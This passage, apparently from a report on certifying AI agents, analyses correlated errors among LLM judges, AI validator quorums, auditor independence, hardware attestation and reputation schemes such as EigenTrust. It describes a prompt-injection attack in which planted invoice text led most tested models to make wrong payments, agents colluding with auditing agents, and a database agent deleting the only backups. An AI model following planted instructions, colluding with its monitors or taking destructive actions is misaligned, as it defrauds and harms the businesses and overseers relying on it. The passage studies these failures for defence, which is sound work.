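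On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of certifiers, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. The majority vote of the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

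| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never meaningfully beat its best member, but it did beat the average member, which was right 67.5% of the time on the main dataset. The students' programs showed the same pattern. Finding the best judge also requires a set of cases with known answers, and the best judge differed between datasets, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI.

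All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a relying party would be badly mistaken to treat nine matching verdicts from different models as nearly certain to be right.

Kohli then tried other ways of combining the same votes. One method estimated each judge's error pattern and weighted its votes accordingly. Another weighted judges by their accuracy, measured using the correct answers for part of the data. The best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than plain majority voting on AlphaNLI.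 Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The results also bear on whether such a panel's failure rate has a floor. With nine judges, the first section's two explanations for shared errors, a common cause and cases of varying difficulty, no longer predict the same counts. Given the panel's average error rate and correlation, a common cause would make all nine judges wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 items and all nine right on about 116. If difficulty instead follows a beta distribution, the predicted counts are about 48 and 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290.

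So this panel's error rate shows little sign of a floor, and requiring unanimous approval would probably keep reducing errors as judges were added, but slowly. On the same assumptions, eighteen judges would still all be wrong on about 24 items. Adding judges to a majority vote would gain almost nothing, because the vote would still fail on every item that misleads most judges.

### Changing the company or repeating the model

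Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. In the nine-judge panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

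Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found something similar among more than 350 models answering multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

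This measure doesn't translate directly to certificates, because two certifiers that can only pass or refuse an agent always give the same answer when both are wrong about it. How often both are wrong matters instead, and Kohli's correlations capture that. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's, and found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own company. A certifier's model may likewise miss a fault in an agent because both models make the same mistake.

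Asking one model several times gives even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by sampling the same model repeatedly with some randomness. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse of two answers is designed to look attractive, errors within the Qwen3 juries had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, so five votes were worth little more than one. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Errors within the MiniMax juries were less correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706, but five votes were still worth only about 1.3 or 1.4 independent ones. Juries that mixed different models also fell short of what independent votes would achieve.

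### How much agreement to expect

All these studies compare the agreement they found with the agreement expected from independent judges, and that baseline is open to dispute. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. They reanalyse data from Kim's earlier paper, which Garg co-wrote.

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting and all questions equally hard. Jo and colleagues instead estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, predicted the models' results from these, and measured the correlation that remained. In the data where models had agreed 60% of the time, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. The models might have looked too similar only because the same questions were hard for them.

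But Jo and colleagues also found a weakness in their correction for question difficulty. It infers difficulty from the models' results, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions they get wrong because of it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between the models seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. In the larger and more varied set of models, some similarity remained that difficulty could not reasonably explain, and it depended on which company had built the models.

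Forecasting shows how much the baseline matters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), had an average correlation of 0.77. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they faced the same outcomes. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that were hard to predict rather than a mistake the models shared.

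This objection is weaker against the nine-judge study, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much the hundred people had disagreed about each item rather than by the models' own errors. The 94% prediction already allowed for three levels of difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between real and independent judges. Ten levels explained 13.5%, and across all the datasets at least 66% of the gap remained. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which would preserve any correlation due to difficulty and remove the rest. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

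The effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so the judges' shared errors didn't come mainly from items that people also found ambiguous. They may still have come from items that are easy for people but hard for language models in general. For example, the judges chose "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of the errors on the items all nine got wrong.

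Whether the judges fail together because an item is hard or because they share a weakness makes no difference to someone relying on the panel's verdict. Knight and Leveson had made the same point about programs. But the cause matters when choosing the next certifier. If an agent's fault is hard for any examiner to find, another kind of examiner will struggle too. If it is hard only for language models, a human examiner could help a great deal. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three sentence datasets, about twice the figure for the nine models. That comparison favours people, however, because their own majority defined the correct answers.

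### From judging text to auditing agents

Several of the nine judges are old, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. More accurate models could make less correlated errors, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their errors are more correlated.

Newer models still share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from how often they gave that answer in similar cases. More expensive models from the same three companies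 did so 94.8% of the time. No panel of judges reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

Those 84 cases were selected because Jev was confident. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, from about 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset. Many of the 84 cases were also debatable. Several people had marked the text in 72 of them, and they disagreed on 62.

A larger limitation of all these tests, as evidence about certifying agents, is that the judges in each test read the same short text and chose from a few answers, so they could not look for different evidence. Two certifiers examining a supplier's agent might make the same errors less often if they tried different attacks, inspected its logs or interviewed the staff who run it, and more often if they used the same test conversations and gave the transcripts to similar models. None of these studies measured either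 case.

The test items also came from fixed collections, and nobody had chosen them to fool this panel. A supplier with a leaky agent has a reason to look for behaviour that the certifiers' models all miss. It could try variations on publicly available models first. The more similar the certifiers' models are to the public ones, the more likely it is that a trick that works on a public model will work on the whole panel.

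## Quorums of AI validators: honest votes for a wrong decision

Engineers have long had voting methods that keep a group of computers working when some of them send false messages. Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents that check other agents' actions. The designers call these certifiers validators. Each validator votes on a proposed action, such as a payment or a database change, and the action goes ahead once a quorum, a set minimum number of validators, has signed an approval.

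The older methods provide Byzantine fault tolerance, named after the generals in a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A system of 3f + 1 participants can tolerate f that behave arbitrarily, for example by lying, colluding or telling different participants different things. With four participants and one liar, a decision needs three signatures, so the honest three can approve it even if the liar refuses to sign. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is the liar, so the system can't approve two contradictory decisions unless an honest participant signs both. The decision is also correct because every honest participant runs the same program on the same data and computes the right answer.

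### When nobody lies

AI validators may approve a wrong decision even when they all vote honestly and the voting protocol works as designed. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a request to let an account with read-only access to a production system make changes to it. Several AI validators receive the same request and evidence. Each one identifies itself properly, replies on time and signs a single vote. A quorum approves the request, although the change breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system isolated.

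He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can prevent honest validators from approving a bad action. Any set of signed approvals that the rule accepts could also have come from the same validators if they had all misjudged a bad action, and the rule would still have accepted it. The system therefore needs something besides votes, such as an ordinary program that can check the answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a measured limit on how many validators will approve the same bad action.

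### Choosing a threshold with three allowances

He and Yu develop the last option. Suppose there are N validators and an action needs q approvals. They make three separate allowances:

- f is the number of validators that may lie.
- e is the largest number of honest validators expected to approve the same bad action.
- u is the largest number of honest validators whose votes a good action may lose.

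A good action loses votes when validators wrongly refuse it, abstain or reply too late. It can also lose votes because of formatting differences. If two validators approve the same storage permission but write its fields in a different order, software that compares fingerprints of the text will count their votes as approvals of different things.

The threshold q must meet three conditions. A bad action can collect f + e approvals, so q must be higher:

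q > f + e.

Two groups of q validators share at least 2q − N members. To prevent contradictory decisions, this overlap must contain at least one honest validator:

2q − N > f.

Finally, a good action can count on only N − f − u approvals, since the liars may withhold theirs:

q ≤ N − f − u.

The second condition doesn't include e, because an honest validator that misjudges an action still signs only one vote. This condition matters when the system must choose between alternatives, such as two conflicting changes to the same server. A manufacturer that is only deciding whether to trust one supplier's agent can ignore it. If e and u are both zero, the conditions give the classical result that 3f + 1 validators need a threshold of 2f + 1.

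He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two panels of seven validators, using invented numbers:

| | Mixed panel | Seven copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Liars (f) | 1 | 1 |
| Shared wrong approvals (e) | 2 | 5 |
| Unusable votes (u) | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold needed to stop a bad action | At least 4 | 7 |
| Threshold needed to prevent contradictions | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| Approvals a good action can count on | 5 | 4 |
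| Workable threshold | 5 | None |

With seven copies of one model, a bad action might get six approvals while a good one gets only four, so any threshold that lets the good action pass also lets the bad one pass. The first and third conditions can both hold only if the honest validators outnumber f + e + u. Among the copies, e + u is already seven, and only six validators are honest. Adding more copies would not help if the shared errors grew in proportion.

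A simpler approach would count the shared wrong approvals as extra liars and use the classical formula. The mixed panel would then need 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10 validators. Separate allowances reduce that to seven, but only if somebody can estimate e and u.

Estimating them requires many test cases with known answers. In the example, each limit has a 5% chance of failing, so more than two honest validators might approve up to one bad action in twenty. A much stronger guarantee requires far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the limit fails less than once in a million bad actions, a tester would need to try about three million bad actions without a failure.

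The estimates also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest renewing them about every 30 days, and immediately if any validator's model changes. Because the estimates are averages over routine cases, they give no protection against an attacker who knows the panel and searches for the rare cases that fool it.

### Forcing variety on the panel

An earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), describes a prototype for cloud computing systems. In one example, a database agent runs short of disk space and decides to delete a folder named "active". The agent mistakes the contents for backups still in progress, but they are the only copies from which the database could be restored. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls would not stop it.

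The prototype scores how much harm an action could do and chooses two, four or seven validators accordingly. It ranks the candidates by their record in the field and by how much variety they would add. It then adds them one at a time, skipping any that would give the panel too many members from one model family or with one role. It also skips a candidate whose past errors correlate too closely with those of a current member, and this limit is stricter for more harmful actions.

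The validators' instructions give them different roles, with one acting as a security auditor, another as a database administrator and another as a reviewer of backups. Each approval counts for more if the validator has a good record and high confidence, and validators in critical roles can veto an action. The program that carries out approved actions repeats the selection of validators, so a dishonest organiser can't substitute a panel more likely to approve.

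He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates covering server management, databases and access rights. They used 100 to estimate the validators' reliability and correlations, and excluded ambiguous cases from the main results. The validators judged each of the remaining 120 unsafe and 250 safe actions five times.

| Method | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI | 34.7% | 2.1% |
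| Single AI validator | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The varied panel approved about two of the 600 unsafe trials. It added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% probably overstates the benefit of variety. The single validator was the same agent that had proposed the action. The one-model panel used a compact model, while the varied panel could also draw on two leading general-purpose models, so some of its advantage may come from better models. He and Yu did not test a single strong validator that had no part in proposing the action.

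The validators' roles seem to have mattered almost as much as the models. When every validator received generic instructions, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe actions and refused 15.1% of safe ones. Removing the vetoes raised unsafe approvals to 3.7%, and ignoring the validators' confidence raised them to 2.1%.

He and Yu also resampled the results to simulate different correlations between the validators' errors. The varied panel approved 0.1% of unsafe actions at a correlation of zero, 0.4% at 0.25, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. The nine judges in the previous section had a correlation of 0.39, which would put the panel's approval rate for unsafe actions between 0.4% and 0.8%.

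Real attacks could be harder to catch than these scenarios. All 500 came from the same set of templates, and He and Yu wrote the rules that decided which actions were safe. Their later paper recommends testing on whole families of tasks not used for calibration. The validators also relied on evidence compiled by the proposing agent and on system data fetched by one control program. Using different models gives little protection if that information is false, just as having three signers did not protect Bybit from a falsified website.

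### When some validators are compromised

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a system in which validators check software written by AI agents. Each validator can approve a piece of work, issue a warning or block it. To simulate attacks on this system, the researchers replaced some of its five validators with ones that approved everything. The honest validators judged correctly 70% of the time.

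Requiring unanimous approval gave the best protection. Fewer than 1% of bad pieces of work got through with two compromised validators, 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. Under majority voting, 2.2% got through with just two compromised validators.

In these figures, the honest validators made their errors independently. With four of the five compromised, the one honest validator approved 14.8% of bad work. With three compromised, both honest validators had to make that mistake, so the rate was 0.148 × 0.148, or 2.2%. If the two always made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 14.8%.

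A unanimity rule can reject a lot of good work even without an attack. In another simulation, with three validators whose judgement was no better than a coin toss, the rule let through only 1.6% of bad work but refused 87.6% of good work.

The researchers also simulated validators that blocked everything. One such validator was enough to stop all work under unanimity, under majority voting, and even when a single approval would normally suffice, because no number of approvals can override a block in this system. A plain 5-of-7 threshold without vetoes, as in He and Yu's example, would still work with one such validator. Their prototype is more exposed, because a compromised validator in a critical role could veto one action after another.

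Prifti and colleagues defend the block by arguing that people notice it, whereas a wrongful approval may go unnoticed. The log records which validator was responsible, and a person can settle the matter. This is a reasonable trade for software that can wait for a reviewer, but it is less attractive for an agent that has to repair a failing hospital system within minutes.

### Grading an auditor's independence

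A relying party would like to know whether certifiers are likely to fail together before it has collected thousands of test results. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose model of shared faults appeared in the first section, propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does it share with the agent? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
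|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or AI provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the audited organisation | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only before the record was signed and logged |
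| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, or the auditor uses fixed checks that others can repeat | Only someone who has broken the protected hardware |

The audit's grade is the lowest of the three grades, since an attacker can choose the weakest point. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own account. If either side won't disclose which technology it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1.

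Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an agent that matches invoices with orders. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. An internal audit team finds and reports 5.9% of the first two kinds of fault and none of the other two when it uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-evident records finds and reports at least 77.3% of each kind.

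These figures are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured. For the internal team, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses come from a common cause. By the formula in the first section, the second agent then catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so it reports 5.9% of those missed faults (0.6 × 9.9%). Other reasonable values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less favourable assumption about its technology.

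The comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and protected records. A company that pays for an outside auditor without asking which model it uses may therefore gain less than one that gives its own staff better tools.

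The single grade also hides large differences between auditors. That internal team gets a grade of 1, and so does a regulator-appointed auditor that uses different technology but has to rely on the provider's logs. The second auditor can't detect a rewritten log. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

Even genuine evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a collection of web records in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the recording tool's limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a record can prove that nobody changed it, but not that it covers the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

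### Counting attestations by their origins

A relying party that receives several attestations also needs to know how many separate sources they come from. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every attestation.

Suppose a supplier's agent has certificates from Alpha, Beta and Gamma, and Alpha and Beta both relied on the same laboratory's test report. An attacker can affect all three certificates by corrupting the laboratory and Gamma, so the fewest parties the attacker must corrupt is two. If Gamma had also used the report, the number would be one. Reiter and Stubblebine's measure for PGP is similar. It counts the fewest intermediaries whose removal breaks every path.

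Pandey and colleagues looked for separate origins in two real collections. The first contained 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions. About 75% appeared on only one authority's lists, and about 15% appeared on those of three or more. The share with several separate origins may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because some authorities copy each other's decisions.

The second collection contained 450 software packages from npm, a public library of code. Three records can show where a package came from: the library's own entry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the project's code repository. All three were available for 16% of the packages. But the build record and the repository statement both came from GitHub, so no package had records from three separate sources, and an attacker who took over a project's repository could forge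 both.

Two separate origins can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. If up to k origins may be corrupt, recovering the right answer takes more than 2k origins in total, so tolerating one corrupt origin takes at least three and tolerating two takes at least five. With fewer, the safe response is to stop and ask a person.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with an agent that pays invoices. The agent had five documents about each payment, and in some trials an attacker had planted an instruction in one of them to change the payee, account or amount. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the instruction, but the four other models followed it every time they read only the altered document. When these four read all five documents together and decided for themselves, they made a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. The researchers then had each model read each document separately, and a program accepted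 a value only if at least four documents supported it. None of the models made a wrong payment under this system.

However, the same model read all five documents. If it misread them all in the same way, the program would count five matching errors as five separate confirmations. The guarantee depends on the model reading the unaltered documents correctly.

### Hardware attestation and its verifiers

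Grade 3 evidence in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme usually depends on hardware attestation. A protected part of a processor records which software is running and signs a report with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. A verifier then checks the report against the expected values. The manufacturer could use this to learn which version of an agent its supplier is running, but not whether that version leaks data.

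The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on this subject. Its May 2026 draft, *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues), was due to expire on 6 November. A modern server may contain processors and AI chips from several makers, and a single verifier may not have the information to check them all. In one arrangement, a lead verifier divides the evidence among specialised verifiers and combines their results. In another, the verifiers pass the evidence along a chain, and each checks the part it can assess.

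Neither arrangement provides a second opinion, because each component normally gets only one check. Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a "single point of failure", since it can approve a malicious machine whatever the others find. In a chain, any compromised verifier can insert false results. The draft recommends that each verifier sign its own results, which stops the others from changing them but doesn't stop a compromised verifier from signing false ones.

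An earlier draft, *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a threshold rule. It proposes that the relying party collect and combine results from several verifiers, because a verifier may behave inconsistently. The draft was due to expire in April 2025.

Several verifiers can still share a weakness in the hardware. The TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, affected hardware attestation from several vendors. If an attacker obtains a valid signature on a false report, every verifier that checks the signature will accept it. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that none of their evidence grades can reveal this kind of compromise. A manufacturer that requires attestations from two makers' chips therefore can't assume that the attestations will fail independently. It also needs evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as the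 results of its own tests on the supplier's agent.

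## Certifiers weighted by their reputation

He and Yu measured validators' records on cases with known answers, and their prototype gave more weight to validators with good records. Anyone can set up as a certifier on an open network, and a manufacturer looking for a supplier there has no such records. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registers of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, is meant to supply them. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

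### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Each rating is a number with optional labels that describe what it measures. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and any operators the owner has authorised.

The Validation Registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification is for certifiers in the stricter sense. An agent's owner asks a particular validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a score from 0 to 100. Because the owner picks the validator, this allows certifier shopping. But the requests are public, so a relying party could see the failures unless the owner had tried out the validator in private first.

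The first draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) allowed the validator to be a single trusted agent or a k-of-n committee. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) reports that ERC-8294, an extension proposed in June 2026, would let the relying party require several validators and specify how many different operators must run them. Someone would still have to establish that the operators really are different, which nobody could tell from the signature count at Ronin.

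The standard leaves most of the judgement to the relying party. The caller must list the reviewers, and the contract returns a plain average of their ratings. The designers expected other firms to work out which reviewers should be on the list.

### Who writes the ratings

The registers have grown quickly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registered identities on 3 August 2026, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 for October. By early December, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a data vendor's live page, showed 2.36 million, so either registrations surged after October or ASPERN and *AgentValve* count them differently. ASPERN's page also showed 912,753 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of the rated agents had exactly one rater.

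For the most thorough study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them, so at that point a relying party had only the ratings. To look for Sybil attacks, they traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

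| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

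Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since customers of one exchange or platform might also get their first money from the same account. But the largest groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of separate customers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

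Manipulating a score is cheap because the contract averages numbers of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps only a little, because an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could still reach 90 by adding ten perfect ratings, which would cost about three cents on Base.

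The numbers are also hard to compare. Some people score out of 5 and others out of 100 under the label "review", and the number under "revenues" is an amount of money. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of payment, and a limit on the influence of any group of wallets with a common funder.

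Agents seem to rarely praise each other directly so far. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that agents on Ethereum rarely rated other agents, and that about 95% had no reviewer by 9 June. An owner could still use an ordinary wallet to return praise.

### EigenTrust: starting from a few trusted parties

A relying party can ignore most fake reviewers if it starts from someone it already trusts. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, automates this by calculating one score for each participant from all participants' experiences with one another. PGP users, by contrast, rated their introducers by hand.

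Let sᵢⱼ be the number of good experiences that participant i has had with participant j, minus the bad ones. EigenTrust turns these into shares that add up to 1 for each participant:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

The division stops a dishonest participant from giving its accomplices enormous scores, as *Web3Recommend* (2023) points out. However many good experiences it invents, it has only one unit of trust to hand out. The overall trust t is then updated repeatedly until it stops changing:

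new tⱼ = (1 − a) · Σᵢ cᵢⱼ · tᵢ + a · pⱼ.

The sum gives more weight to the opinions of trusted participants. In every round, the last term returns a fixed fraction *a* of all trust to a pre-trusted set of participants, and pⱼ is participant j's share of that fraction.

Suppose three certifiers check one another's work. The manufacturer trusts only Alpha in advance and sets a at 0.2. Alpha has had three good experiences with Beta and one with Gamma, so it gives Beta 75% of its trust and Gamma 25%. Beta divides its trust equally between Alpha and Gamma, and Gamma gives all of its trust to Alpha. If Alpha starts with all the trust, the first update leaves Alpha, Beta and Gamma with 20%, 60% and 20%, and the second leaves them with 60%, 12% and 28%. With further updates, the shares settle at 49%, 29% and 22%.

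Now add two colluding certifiers that praise only each other. If none of the three honest certifiers trusts them, their share is zero, and it would still be zero if there were a thousand of them. But suppose they fool Gamma, which moves half of its trust to one of them:

| Certifier | No link to the clique | Gamma fooled, a = 0.2 | Gamma fooled, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 49% | 34% | 59% |
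| Beta | 29% | 21% | 22% |
| Gamma | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| The clique | 0% | 30% | 6% |

When a is 0.2, the clique ends up with twice as much trust as Gamma, the only outsider that vouched for it. Its members never pass trust back to the others, so they keep 80% of what they hold in each round, and their total grows to five times what they receive from outside per round. With no pre-trusted set, they would eventually hold all the trust. A larger a limits the clique's share but makes the result depend mostly on Alpha, and the manufacturer wanted several certifiers to avoid depending on one.

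*Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) tests EigenTrust against six kinds of simulated attack on an online marketplace. EigenTrust gave simple fraudsters scores close to zero, but it failed against sellers who cheated only some of the time and against "spies", who behave well themselves and pass the trust they earn to accomplices. In both cases the attackers' scores rose quickly after the attack began.

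A service called Agent Veil Protocol intends to run EigenTrust on ERC-8004's ratings, but it may have little usable data. EigenTrust can pass trust only along chains of ratings. If agents rarely rate each other and most have a single rater, most chains will end after one step, much as they did in the PGP web.

Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, also starts from pre-trusted parties, but it limits the money at risk instead of calculating a score. One participant's trust in another is a credit line in dollars. The first lines come from the pre-trusted parties, and others arise when a buyer pays a seller and leaves a good review. A payment goes through only if enough unused credit connects the buyer to the seller, and a bad review permanently uses up the credit along the way. If honest participants have extended two $10 credit lines to a group of fake agents, they can lose at most $20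 through those lines, even if the group invents 10,000 members. This works well for payments, but it would not limit the damage from leaked drawings, which may be worth far more than the price of the order.

### Weighted majority: halving the weight after each error

The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1989, adjusts each certifier's weight based only on its errors. Each certifier starts with a weight of 1, and the manufacturer follows whichever side has more total weight. Once the manufacturer learns the truth about an agent, it halves the weight of every certifier that was wrong.

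Littlestone and Warmuth proved a limit on how often this rule can be wrong. With n certifiers, the total weight starts at n. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the total was on the wrong side, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M wrong votes, the total is at most n · (3/4)ᴹ. A certifier that has erred m times still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total. Solving for M gives

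M ≤ 2.41 · (m + log₂ n).

If the best of ten certifiers makes five errors, the manufacturer makes at most 20, however badly the other nine behave. The proof doesn't assume that the certifiers are independent or honest. Nine colluding certifiers would win every plain majority vote, but weighting by reputation reduces their influence each time they are caught in an error.

A variant of this rule comes much closer to matching the best certifier. The manufacturer follows one certifier chosen at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and cuts the weight of each certifier that was wrong by 10% instead of 50%. If nobody can predict the choice, the expected number of errors with ten certifiers is at most about 1.05m + 23, where m is the number of errors the best certifier makes. When the best certifier makes 1,000 errors, this limit is about 1,080, compared with about 2,400 for the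 original rule.

Both guarantees are relative to the best certifier on the panel. If every certifier overlooks agents that write customer data into a shared log, reweighting them can't catch those agents. The best stable reweighting of Kohli's nine AI judges closed only 11% of the gap to independent judges.

The algorithm also needs the truth about every case, but the manufacturer learns nothing about the agents it turns away. If overly strict certifiers ever gain most of the weight, the manufacturer will refuse every agent and get no new evidence to correct the weights.

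### When failures are rare

Suppose a certifier has approved 300 agents and none has caused any known harm. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%. For n agents with no known failures, this bound is about 3/n, which is why a guarantee as strong as He and Yu's one in a million takes so much testing.

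Even 1% is optimistic, because it covers only the failures that somebody notices. If people notice one leak in ten, nearly 10% of the approved agents could be leaky despite the clean record. In the earlier example, one in ten of the suppliers' agents was bad, so a certifier that approved everybody without checking could have almost the same record.

The calculation also treats the 300 agents as separate trials. If they all run on five underlying models, and each model either leaks or doesn't, there have been only five trials, and the upper bound is 45%. The record may be no guide at all to an agent built on a sixth model, or to one with new powers such as signing contracts.

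Neither way of computing weights handles this well. Under weighted majority, certifiers that have never been caught in an error all keep a weight of 1, so a careless certifier that hasn't been caught counts as much as a careful one. EigenTrust distinguishes between them, but mainly by how much work they have done. A certifier with 300 good results and one disastrous false pass has a net score of 299, so it gets about three times as much trust from the same customer as one with 100 good results and no failures.

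### Saving up a reputation and spending it

A dishonest certifier can exploit reputation weighting. It builds a spotless record by reviewing only simple agents that any certifier would pass, such as those that order office chairs. Then it sells one false pass to a supplier for whom approval is worth millions.

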